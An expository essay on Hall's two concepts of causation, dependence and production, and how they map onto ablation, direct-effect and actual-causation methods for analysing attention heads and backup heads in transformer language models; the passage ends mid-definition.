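# Dependence and production: two conceptions of causation applied to neural network components

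## Two meanings of "cause" and the parts of a transformer

When people call one event the cause of another, they may mean either dependence or production. An effect depends on an event if the effect would not have happened without it. An event produces an effect if it brings the effect about through a chain of steps that actually took place. The two relations usually occur together, and ordinary speech uses one word for both. But an event can produce an effect that does not depend on it, if something else would have brought about the effect in its absence. This can happen inside the neural networks behind modern language models, where researchers try to work out which internal parts cause a given output.

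In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Hall describes Suzy and Billy competing to be the first to shatter a bottle with a rock. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. Suzy's throw therefore produced the breaking, even though the breaking does not depend on her throw. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases like this, in which one cause brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have brought about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), nearly everyone judges that the preempting event is a cause.

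One objection is that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have broken a moment later, so this particular breaking did depend on her. Hall answers with a variant he credits to Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. The rock is programmed to make the bottle shatter at exactly the time and in exactly the way it did, but it never has to intervene because Suzy's throw already does this. Even the timing of the breaking no longer depends on her throw, nor does anything else about it, yet she still broke the bottle.

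The usual definition of dependence comes from David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), when two distinct events both happened, the second depends on the first if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. Hall's rule for deciding what would have happened is to take the state of the world at the time of the first event, change it just enough to remove that event while leaving everything earlier as it was, let the laws of nature run forward, and see whether the second event still happens. For effects that come in degrees, such as a numerical score, dependence means that the score would have been different. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but that, because of preemption, causation does not require it.

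Production is harder to define. Hall conveys the idea with verbs such as "generate" and "bring about", and admits to being more confident of the distinction than of any particular analysis of production. The working idea is that a cause is connected to its effect by a series of events, each leading to the next. Suzy's rock leaves her hand, crosses the gap and strikes the glass. Billy's throw has no such connection to the breaking, because the bottle had already broken when his rock arrived. Both dependence and production, as Hall uses the terms, hold between particular events on a particular occasion. The claim that Suzy's throw broke this bottle is therefore different from the general claim that throwing rocks breaks bottles. For a language model, an occasion is a single run on a single text.

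### What a transformer adds up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often measure a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. After "The manager", for instance, they might take the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

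Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between by following the residual stream, a picture they take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model then passes through its layers, and each layer adds to the running total at every token position:

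z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads in that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. Layers only add to the stream, so a vector added by an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its negative. We follow *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) in using "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole layer, one head or one neuron.

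An attention head carries information from one token position to another, in two operations that Elhage and colleagues treat as separable. The first determines which positions the head draws on, by comparing a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones. This gives each position a weight, and the weights sum to one. The second determines what the head copies. A fixed matrix transforms the residual stream at each of those positions, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a head whose matrix turns "Monday" into a vector that raises the logit of "Tuesday". Whether that head helps on a given text depends on how much weight it gives to the position of "Monday". Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's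 output, so only a later component can respond to what a head writes.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each with a fixed input pattern and a fixed output vector. A neuron measures how well the residual stream matches its input pattern, then applies a non-linear function to the result to get a single number, its activation. It multiplies its output vector by this activation, and the layer's output is the sum of the scaled vectors.

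After the last layer comes a normalisation step. In many models it divides the stream by its root mean square, a measure σ of its overall size, and rescales each entry by a learned constant. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the result into logits. Apart from the division, every step from the stream to the logits is linear, and the stream is itself a sum. If σ keeps the value it had on the run in question, the logit of any token therefore splits into one contribution per component:

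logit of w = (1/σ) × Σ (output of component c) · (direction of w)

The sum runs over all components at the last token position, including the starting vector, and "direction of w" stands for the learned rescaling combined with the unembedding. The split is exact for the run it describes, but it does not predict the result of another run, because σ depends on every component. Rushing and Nanda point out that removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining terms count for more.

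### Removing a component

It is clear what it means for Suzy not to throw, but a head has no comparable resting state. It adds some vector on every run, so an experimenter who wants to know what would have happened without it has to choose what to put in its place. This replacement is called an ablation, and researchers use three main kinds. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other text.

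Zeros are the simplest replacement but also the most suspect, because later layers may never have received a stream without that vector. Their behaviour may then reflect the unusual input more than the head's role. Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally do not regard zero ablation as principled unless zero is the unit's normal value. Resampling keeps each replacement realistic, but the result varies with the text the replacement came from, so experimenters average over several texts.

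The choice of ablation also changes what the experiment tests. Suppose a head raises the logits of "is" and "are" alike after "The manager", because a verb should come next. Its output on "The managers" would be much the same, so resampling from that text would show no effect, while zero ablation would lower the logit of "is". Resampling tests whether the head matters for choosing a singular verb over a plural one, and zero ablation tests whether it matters for producing a verb at all. Some philosophers hold that every causal claim implicitly contrasts one event with some alternative. Ablations make this contrast explicit, and a report that a head "has no effect" means little unless it states the contrast.

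### Total, direct and indirect effect

After choosing a replacement, the experimenter must also choose how to treat the rest of the network, because later components take the altered stream as input and may change their own outputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the possibilities using three definitions from the statistics of causal inference. They treat the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each variable's value is fixed by an equation from the variables it depends on. Let u be the input text, Z the component, z its actual output, z′ the replacement, and Y the logit of interest. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets Z to z′ regardless of its own equation.

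The total effect lets everything downstream respond:

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

The direct effect holds all other components, written M, at the values m(u) that they had on the actual run:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

The indirect effect does the reverse. It keeps the component at its actual output and gives the others their ablation values, m̃:

IE = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

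Gould and colleagues give a practical way to measure the indirect effect. They ablate the head, let the later layers run, and then replace the ablated output in the residual stream with the original at the very end. Mueller, however, uses "indirect effect" for the change after an ordinary ablation, which McGrath and colleagues call the total effect.

An invented example shows how far the numbers can diverge. Head A adds 3 to the logit difference. A later head B adds nothing when A's signal is in the residual stream and 2.5 when it is missing. Everything else adds 1, and σ stays fixed.

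| Run | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A set to zero, B free to respond | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| A set to zero, B held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A restored, B as it was after the ablation | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

The total effect of removing A is −0.5, the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +2.5. Ranking by total effect alone would put A below the miscellaneous remainder, although A supplied three quarters of the score. B corresponds to Billy in this example.

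McGrath and colleagues simplify further, to a model with one input u, one component x that equals u, and an output y = x + f(x, u). They ask which functions f would make setting x to zero have no total effect on y. One is self-repair, where f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise, which expresses the Smart Rock case as an equation. The other is erasure, where f = −x, so a later component cancels what x adds.

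If u = 3 in both cases, the output is 3 with or without x under self-repair, and 0 with or without x under erasure. Both cases have a total effect of 0, a direct effect of −3 and, by Gould and colleagues' method, an indirect effect of +3. Yet x supplied the whole output under self-repair, while its contribution was cancelled under erasure. Theцases differ in the value of f on the intact run, which is 0 under self-repair and −3 under erasure. A large direct effect with a small total effect therefore does not prove that x has a backup.

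### Which method goes with which relation

Ablating a component and letting everything downstream respond closely follows Hall's rule for dependence. The earlier layers stay as they were, one value changes, and the network's own equations run forward in place of the laws of nature. Splitting the actual run into contributions is a way of looking for production, since it aims to identify what each component contributed to the model's actual output. Mueller argues that interpretability research, the study of how such models work inside, has mostly taken the dependence notion of cause for granted. Yet the field's stated aim often sounds like finding production. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic explanation as an account of the entities and activities "responsible for producing or maintaining" a phenomenon, and interventions on the parts as the way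 to learn what each contributes.

The match between methods and relations is only a guide, partly because the direct effect is itself a counterfactual quantity. It is how much the logit would change if one component's output changed and all the others stayed the same. With zero ablation and σ held fixed, its size equals the component's term in the sum. Decomposing the run therefore gives the same number as a rather artificial ablation, so the arithmetic alone cannot show that production is anything beyond dependence.

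The sum also records only the last step of the chain. A head at an earlier token position may have started the process that led to the output, but it has no direct effect on the final logits because its signal has to pass through some later head to get there. Finding production therefore means tracing the signal back from the components that wrote to the output to the ones that supplied them. Another difficulty is that Billy's rock clearly never touched the intact bottle, whereas every component adds some vector on every run, so whether a head "operated" is often a matter of how much it added and in which direction.

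These difficulties matter most where components are redundant. Suppose that two heads could each supply the signal for the right answer, and that removing either one alone barely changes the logits. Only one of them may have been active, with the other ready to replace it, or both may have been active when either would have sufficed, which philosophers call overdetermination. The small total effects are consistent with both cases. McGrath and colleagues met a version of this problem in their own results and left open whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate once it is removed.

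## Why philosophers separate dependence from production

Hall arrives at the distinction by examining the simplest attempt to define causation as dependence. The definition needs repairs to handle preemption, and he finds that these repairs rest on principles that contradict it. He considers causation between particular events, in a broad sense that ignores what people find worth mentioning. In this sense, the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning is, even though few people would mention it.

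On the simple analysis, an event c is a cause of a distinct event e if and only if e depends on c. Preemption is a problem for the "only if". Hall illustrates this with a small network of "neurons" that either fire or stay silent, and that can stimulate or inhibit one another. Neurons a and c fire at the same time. Neuron c makes d fire, and d makes e fire. Neuron a would have made e fire through b, but c inhibits b. The firing of c is clearly a cause of the firing of e, yet e would have fired even if c had not. Philosophers call this early preemption, because the cause stops the backup process before the effect occurs.

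Defenders of the analysis answer that c is a cause of e if a chain of dependence links the two, even if e does not depend directly on c. Here, d would not have fired without c, and e would not have fired without d, because c had already inhibited b. The second dependence holds only if we keep the past fixed when we suppose that d did not fire. If we instead inferred that c had not fired either, b would have fired, and e would no longer depend on d.

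Chains of dependence do not help with late preemption, where only the effect itself cuts off the backup process. Suzy's race with Billy is an example, because his rock is still in the air when the bottle breaks. If her rock had vanished at any moment in its flight, his would have broken the bottle anyway. The breaking therefore depends on no stage of the process that led to it, so no chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the breaking.

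### What the further repairs borrow

One possible solution is to look at the details of the effect. Lewis came to define causation by influence. Roughly, c influences e if small changes in c would have changed e, and causes are linked to effects by chains of influence. But a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock can change how the bottle breaks without causing it to break. In Yablo's Smart Rock case, Suzy's throw does cause the breaking, but with the Smart Rock standing by, neither her throw nor any later stage in her rock's flight influences it. In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer also argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and suggests that the missing element is physical connection.

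Another repair uses the connection between events. A series of events with no gaps in space or time connects Suzy's throw to the breaking. One could count c as a cause of e if such a series joins them and each event in it would have depended on the earlier ones had certain other events, such as Billy's throw, not happened. Under a different proposal that Lewis made earlier, whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Suzy's throw, the flight and the impact are just as they would have been without Billy. Without him, the breaking would have depended on her throw, so her throw should count as a cause here too.

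Hall leaves the details of both repairs open. What matters to him is that they are the natural moves to make, and that each relies on a general principle about causation which the simple analysis did not contain. He ends up with five such principles:

- Transitivity: whatever causes one of an event's causes is also a cause of that event.
- Locality: an unbroken series of causal intermediates in space and time connects each cause to its effect.
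- Intrinsicness: the internal character of a process, together with the laws, settles its causal structure.
- Dependence: if e depends on a wholly distinct event c, then c is a cause of e.
- Omissions: the failure of an event to happen can be a cause, and can also be an effect.

The careful version of Intrinsicness concerns an effect together with all its causes back to some earlier time. If copies of these events occurred elsewhere in the same arrangement and under the same laws, each copy of a cause would be a cause of the copied effect.

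### The escort pilot

In one of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy as her escort in a fighter. An enemy pilot appears, Billy shoots him down, and Suzy drops her bombs as planned. If Billy had not fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down. This is double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on his shot, so by Dependence his shot is a cause of it. Hall reports that people's intuitions about the case vary a good deal, but he bases his argument on showing that the verdict conflicts with each of Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness.

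Counting Billy's shot as a cause of the bombing conflicts with Locality. The dogfight happens hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it, and nothing travels from there to her plane, so the shot would have to act at a distance. So would a collision between billiard balls that prevents a second collision, when the second would have prevented a third. Almost any law of motion would then permit action at a distance, and a substantive question in physics would become trivial. A common reply is to fill the gap with omissions, such as the enemy's failure to approach and his failure to fire. Hall answers that these omissions, if they have locations at all, are located where the enemy would have met Suzy. That need not be anywhere she actually flew, because she might have swerved on seeing him.

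Dependence also conflicts with Intrinsicness. Suppose the enemy was waiting for orders by radio, and his base would have told him to attack Suzy. The bombing then depends on Billy's shot. If the base would instead have called him home, Suzy's flight, Billy's shot and the explosion would be exactly as before, but the bombing would no longer depend on the shot, because the enemy was never going to threaten her. So whether the bombing depends on the shot can differ even when these events and the laws are the same. To rescue Intrinsicness, one would have to count the intentions of the officers at the base among the causes of the bombing, which Hall finds ridiculous.

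Transitivity also gives the wrong result. The enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning, and without it he would not have been in the air and Billy would not have fired. The firing depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the firing, so by transitivity the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing, even though it only started a threat that Billy removed.

Omissions cause the same trouble. The bombing depends on the absence of an attack, but no series of events connects that absence to Suzy's plane. Facts outside the history of the bombing, such as whether some other obstacle would have stopped the attack, also affect whether the absence matters. Someone who wants Dependence and Omissions must therefore give up Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness, the principles used in the repairs for preemption.

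Hall thinks all five principles are true, and infers that they describe different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness hold of production, while Dependence and Omissions hold of dependence. Preemption is production without dependence, and double prevention is dependence without production. He concedes that his arguments show only that the principles conflict, not that they divide neatly into these two groups, and he adopts the grouping as the most conservative working hypothesis. He doesn't mind if others speak of two kinds of causation under one concept, provided they accept that the two need different analyses.

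The two relations also serve different purposes. When you make a decision, what matters is how the result depends on your choice. Suppose you care only that your team wins, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench and probably lose if you play. You should stay on the bench, even though you could help to produce a victory only by playing. Explanation draws on both relations. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy breaking a window, but trips. We cite her throw to say what led up to the breaking, and his tripping to explain why the window broke even though he had set out to stop her.

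### An attempt to define production

Hall offers a definition of production, which he calls speculative, that starts from sufficiency. A set S of events at time t is sufficient for a later event e if e follows from the laws and the assumption that the events in S, and no others, happen at t. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. His first idea is that if each moment before e has exactly one minimally sufficient set, then the members of those sets are the producers of e.

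This handles the escort case well. Suzy's flight is sufficient for the bombing on its own, because the assumption that nothing else happens removes both Billy and the enemy. Billy's shot is therefore unnecessary and belongs to no minimally sufficient set.

When Suzy and Billy both throw at the bottle, however, each throw is sufficient, so there is no unique set. Hall then uses what he calls a blueprint, a possible process in which the set is unique and whose events match the actual ones. If Suzy had thrown alone, the process would have consisted of her throw, the flight and the impact, all of which actually occurred. If Billy had thrown alone, it would have included his rock striking the glass, which never happened. Only Suzy's throw therefore counts as a producer. Chains of such matches extend the relation to more distant causes.

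Hall finds networks in which a real producer belongs to no minimally sufficient set, and others in which a mere double preventer belongs to the only one, so he adds a check. Let S₀ be the unique minimally sufficient set for e at time t₀, and S₁ the one at a later time t₁. Each member of S₁ must have its own unique minimally sufficient set at t₀, and together these sets must contain exactly the members of S₀. In other words, testing the early events directly against e must give the same producers as tracing back from e one step at a time.

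Hall's definition also explains why production and dependence usually go together. If c belongs to the only minimally sufficient set for e, then the other events at that time are not enough for e, and without c there would normally be no e. The exception is when whatever replaces c also leads to e. In one of his examples, no rival process is under way while Suzy throws, but if she had not thrown, her idle hand would have brushed a switch and set off a catapult aimed at the same window.

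Hall acknowledges gaps in his account. The definition assumes deterministic laws and rules out causes that act backwards or across a gap in time. The match with a blueprint cannot be exact, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and Hall does not settle in the chapter how close the match must be. Some cases fit neither relation. If a second escort would have shot down the enemy had Billy missed, the bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot did not produce it, but many people would still give him some of the credit. They would not if the backup were an impenetrable shield around Suzy's plane instead of a second escort.

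Another difficulty arises with a unit that fires only when it receives signals from both c and d. Both inputs seem to produce its firing, but inside the unit, the signal from d might only stop one smaller part from inhibiting another. In that case, d is a producer at the level of the whole unit but a double preventer at the level of its parts. Hall tentatively suggests that judgements about production are relative to a level of description.

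### Is dependence a causal relation at all?

Abrams (2021), in *Productive Causation*, accepts that the two relations are distinct but reserves the word "causation" for production. Suppose Suzy switches off the office lights, unaware that Billy is still there, and Charlie stabs him in the dark. Billy would have defended himself if he had seen Charlie coming, so the wound depends on what Suzy did. But Charlie caused it, and Suzy only failed to prevent it. We can trace the wound back to Charlie without mentioning Suzy, whereas her action matters only because of his. On this view, dependence belongs to explanation, which also relies on it in logic and morality, where nothing causes anything. A dependence between events counts as causal only because some production underlies it. For example, the fact that nobody watered a plant may explain its death, but a biochemical process caused it.

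Hall anticipated the objection and grants part of it, since production does seem the more central notion. But he thinks dependence is too important to explanation and decision not to be causal. Schaffer made a similar point against Phil Dowe, who also restricts causation to physical processes. In a line that Abrams quotes, Schaffer says the relation Dowe leaves out "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation". Abrams answers that explanation always needs dependence, whether or not causes are involved.

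Much of this dispute is about which relation to call causation, since both sides accept both relations. The more substantial claim is that production is more fundamental and determines what depends on what. That may be true of everything that happens in a region taken together, but it is not true of the history of a single effect. The breaking of the bottle does not depend on Suzy's throw because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, yet Billy's rock played no part in producing the breaking.

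Michael Strevens is more conciliatory. His *Causal Reality* proposes a single causal "stuff" that people talk about at two levels, one more concrete and one more abstract. *Causality Reunified* (Strevens 2013) compares facts about difference-making with facts about centres of mass. A centre of mass summarises how matter is distributed, and a claim of dependence summarises a network of influences. Even if this is right, the distinction is just as useful, because quite different networks can share a pattern of dependence, as bodies of quite different shapes can share a centre of mass. For example, with two throwers, the breaking depends on neither throw alone, whether one rock arrived first or both arrived together.

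### Triggers and pillars

Schaffer, in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), raises the opposite objection. He argues that cause and effect need no physical connection, because some cases of double prevention are plainly causal. In a cocked gun, for example, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils, and the striker hits the cartridge. The trigger pull clearly causes the shot, but it does so by preventing the sear from preventing the spring from uncoiling. A bullet through the heart kills in a similar way, by stopping the heart from supplying the brain with oxygen. Anyone who excludes such cases from causation must also explain responsibility in some other way. According to Schaffer's *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), the legal philosopher Michael Moore needs a two-part account of responsibility to cover negligence, because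 he denies that absences can be causes.

Hall would class pulling the trigger as dependence without production, which seems a weak description of firing a gun. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, offers a way to distinguish this case from that of Billy, the escort. The sear was holding the spring back while the gun was cocked, and pulling the trigger interrupted this. Billy shot down the enemy pilot before the pilot had begun to hold Suzy back. Skow calls the first pattern interrupting and the second blocking, and argues that only interrupting is causation. Pushing away one of two pillars that lean on each other is interrupting, so the push causes the other pillar to fall.

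In support, Skow returns to the principles that raised problems for the escort case. Something that is already holding a process back must be in contact with it, so whatever stops it from doing so can satisfy Locality. The counterexamples to Transitivity require a threat that never succeeds even briefly, which makes them cases of blocking. And when the sear stops pushing, that is a change, not a mere absence. Skow admits that the argument about Locality is not a proof, and that there are borderline cases of having begun to prevent something. Still, the proposal explains why examples that philosophers draw with the same diagram can seem so different. The standard diagram shows the would-be preventer as inactive throughout, which fits the enemy pilot but not the sear.

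### How much weight intuitions can bear

All these arguments rely on judgements about imagined cases. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, defend Hall's method because he wants to describe how people use the word "cause" and treats conflicts with ordinary judgement as problems for his own theory. They add that a sound method does not guarantee a correct conclusion, and that every such analysis must assume that most speakers share the author's intuitions. The case with two escorts may require a third relation. There may also be production without causation. In an example by Francis Longworth, Billy is driving steadily along an empty road when a drunk driver runs a red light and hits him. Few people would call Billy's steady driving a cause of the crash. Someone might also find a single concept that covers both relations without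 counting too many things as causes, although De Vreese and Weber think this would be hard.

James Woodward defines causes by what would change if someone intervened on them. On this definition, Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing, and no second concept is needed. Woodward cites the bacterium *E. coli*, in which a form of lactose switches on certain genes by disabling the protein that represses them. Biologists call the lactose a cause even though it works by double prevention. De Vreese and Weber reply that biologists also call this "negative control" and contrast it with "positive control", where a substance acts on the genome directly. So the example supports using the word "cause" for both, but biologists still distinguish them when they describe how the switch works.

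Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, argues that no coherent theory can fit the typical person's intuitions both about preemption and about cases where one event creates a threat and also leads to its removal. If so, Hall's stories cannot settle how many concepts of causation people have, but they still show that dependence and production can each occur without the other. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts reduces causation completely to something else, but that several help to separate useful notions such as total cause, contributing cause and actual cause.

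### Two rocks at the same instant

If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, each with enough force to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. It depends on neither throw alone, but it does depend on the pair, because the bottle would have stayed whole if neither rock had been thrown. By the simple analysis, neither throw is a cause, though one could still say that the two together caused the breaking. By Hall's definition, each throw is a producer, because each rock travelled to the bottle and struck it just as it would have done alone, and so each throw matches a blueprint. Abrams also lists overdetermination among the cases of causation without dependence. On a production view, each overdetermining cause is therefore a cause in its own right and a preempted backup is not, even though the effect would still occur if either one alone were removed.

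### From neuron diagrams to a computation graph

Hall draws networks of neurons, but he calls the name "merely picturesque". His diagrams represent events and their relations, and the circles could equally stand for throws or telegrams. In many of his examples, however, it matters whether anything connects two events, whereas in a transformer every influence, including a double preventer's, runs along some connection.

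An invented transformer example has the same structure as the escort case. Head A plays Suzy's role by adding 4 to the logit difference. A later head, E, would lower the logit difference in response to a cue of strength k in the text, but a signal of strength c from head C prevents this. E's output is −max(0, k − c). Head C adds nothing to the logit difference directly, and the final normalisation stays fixed.

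| Run | Cue k | Signal c | Head E | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, intact | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Cue present, C set to zero | 3 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Cue absent, intact | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Cue absent, C set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Connections run from C to E and from E to the output without a gap, so the case doesn't violate Locality. The enemy's missing attack had no clear location, but the zero that E writes has a definite place in the residual stream. Intrinsicness is more useful here because the outputs of A, C and E are identical in the two intact runs, yet the score depends on C only when the cue is present. Whether the score depends on C is determined by an input outside the path from C to the output, just as the enemy's orders determined whether Billy's shot mattered.

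Skow's distinction also has a rough counterpart if layer order stands in for time. Head C keeps a harmful vector from entering the stream, which resembles blocking. Another head might cancel a harmful vector already there, which resembles interrupting. To do so, it would have to add the opposite vector, so unlike C, it would contribute directly to the score.

Even the claim that E did nothing depends on the baseline. Suppose E's output here is 0, but its average over many texts is −1. With a baseline of zero, E did nothing and C only prevented something. If the baseline is the average instead, E contributed +1 and C started a chain that raised the score. This question doesn't arise in Hall's diagrams, where a silent neuron does nothing by definition.

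## Formal tests for the cause of a single outcome

A structural causal model allows a more mechanical test than a judgement about a story. The analyst writes an equation for each variable, notes the values on one occasion, and checks whether a candidate meets a list of conditions. A candidate that meets them is an actual cause, meaning a cause of the particular outcome on that occasion. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many such lists, which give the same results in easy cases but different results in a few hard ones, including an attention head with a backup.

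Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to" and gives "Anna" the highest score. A primary head copies the name from earlier in the sentence, and a later backup head would have copied it if the primary had not. If each head either writes the name or does not, five variables describe the case:

| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Value on this run |
|---|---|---|---|
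| PA | The primary head is available | given | 1 |
| BA | The backup head is available | given | 1 |
| PW | The primary writes the name | PW = PA | 1 |
| BW | The backup writes the name | BW = BA and not PW | 0 |
| N | The model promotes the name | N = PW or BW | 1 |

The usual model of Suzy and Billy has the same equations, with their throws as PA and BA, their hits as PW and BW, and the bottle breaking as N. Ablating the primary head sets PA to 0. PW then becomes 0, BW becomes 1 and N stays at 1, so the name does not depend on the primary head. Real backup heads often compensate for only part of the loss, but the binary model is enough to show where the definitions disagree.

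### Holding the backup at its actual value

The most influential definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published versions of it in 2001 and 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). By the modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is a cause of an outcome if:

- X had the values x, and the outcome occurred;
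- for some other values of X, and some set W of other variables, the outcome fails when X takes the new values and W keeps the values it actually had;
- no smaller part of X would pass the same test.

The set W is called the witness set. To test the primary head, we hold BW at its actual value of 0 and set PA to 0. PW then becomes 0, and since BW is also 0, N falls to 0. The primary head is therefore a cause. The backup is not, because setting BA to 0 leaves PW at 1, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that.

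The direct effect from the first section is a special case of this test, with every other component in W. If a component's direct effect is large enough to change the outcome, the component is a cause by Halpern's definition. The analyst can also hold fewer components fixed, so a head whose signal reaches the output only through later heads can also count as a cause.

Now suppose that two heads both write the name, so that N = H1 or H2, with both at 1. Setting H1 to 0 while H2 keeps its actual value doesn't change N, and the same holds with the heads swapped, so neither head is a cause alone, but the pair is. Halpern accepts this consequence and notes that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes by the modified definition. He also doubts that anyone can prove that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the most we can show is that it is useful.

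The definition has more trouble with switches. In an example from Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch and a train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. A network could contain something similar if an early signal S selected which of two heads copies the name:

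C1 = S, C2 = not S, N = C1 or C2

With S = 1, we can hold C2 at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0. C1 and N then become 0, so S counts as a cause of an outcome that would have occurred anyway. *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, by Beckers and Vennekens, quotes Halpern and Pearl's defense of this result. Halpern and Pearl argue that causal models are valuable for dealing with abnormal circumstances, and that anyone who models each track separately should keep in mind that a track can fail.

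Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone cannot settle every case, and added a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about what is normal. The closest equivalent for an attention head is the ablation baseline, which the experimenter also has to choose.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another test, known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the effect. Sander Beckers formalized it using structural equations in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation gives that result whatever values the remaining variables take. One value directly causes another if it belongs to a set of actual values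 that is sufficient for the other but would not be sufficient without it. A value can also cause a more distant one through a chain of direct causes.

PW = 1 is sufficient on its own for N = 1, and PA = 1 is sufficient for PW = 1, so a chain runs from the primary head to the name. No chain starts from the backup, because any sufficient set that includes BW = 0 also includes PW = 1, which is sufficient alone. When two heads both write, each is a cause in its own right. These verdicts match Hall's on production, and we reach them without asking what would have happened if the primary head had been missing.

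Halpern showed that a version of the NESS test gives the same results as the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition under certain conditions, which hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples. Both also have the problem with switches, since S = 1 is sufficient for C1 = 1, which is sufficient for N = 1.

Beckers and Vennekens try to exclude switches through a compromise between dependence and production. They prove that an effect E depends on an event C exactly when C produces E and, if C had been absent, its absence would have produced the absence of E. Their definition of causation keeps the first condition and weakens the second, requiring only that the absence of C would not also have produced E. Flipping a railway switch therefore does not count as a cause of the train's arrival, because leaving the switch alone would also have produced the arrival, by the other track. They associate production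 with the question "How?", dependence with "What if?" and causation with "Why?".

Their notion of production is wider than Hall's because it allows absences as links in the causal chain. This difference determines the result for the backup head. If PA is 0, the absence of the primary head's signal, together with BA = 1, is sufficient for the backup head to write, and its writing is sufficient for the name. Removing the primary head would therefore also have produced the name, so the primary head is not a cause.

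Beckers and Vennekens do count Suzy's throw as a cause, because they model the race differently. In their model, the bottle breaks if either rock arrives, and a separate record of times shows that Billy's arrived too late. They object to including Suzy's hit in the equation for Billy's hit, because her rock is not part of the mechanism that carries his to the bottle. This objection is reasonable for rocks, but a backup head can read the primary head's output from the residual stream, so a model of the heads should include that connection.

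This makes the case of the backup head more like early preemption, where the backup process stops before the effect occurs. Beckers and Vennekens hold that early preemption and switches have the same structure, and that people judge them differently because a boy is more likely to miss than a railway track is to fail. If we leave it open whether Billy would have hit the bottle, Suzy's throw becomes a cause again. With a network, we can settle the question by running it on the same text without the primary head and checking whether the backup writes. If it does, the primary head is not a cause of N on their account.

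Beckers's later definition, the counterfactual NESS definition, requires that a value be a NESS cause along some path and that the alternative value not be one along the same path or part of it. With PA = 0, the name is promoted through BW instead of along the path from PA through PW to N, so the primary head is a cause. But a switch also counts as a cause, because its other position would produce the outcome along a different path.

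### Lee and Bareinboim's three conditions

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, try to get the switch and preemption right together. By their definition, X = x is a cause of Y = y if some alternative value x′, with or without a set of witnesses, meets three conditions:

- Dependence: changing X to x′ and giving the witnesses chosen values changes Y, and no smaller part of this combined change would do so. The chosen values need not be the actual ones, but a variable can be a witness only if it keeps its value when X alone changes.
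- Production: there is a path from X to Y on which every intermediate changes under the combined change and is itself a cause of Y by this definition. A direct connection meets this condition automatically.
- Asymmetry: in a model where X is x′ from the start, X = x′ does not meet the conditions of dependence and production for the same outcome.

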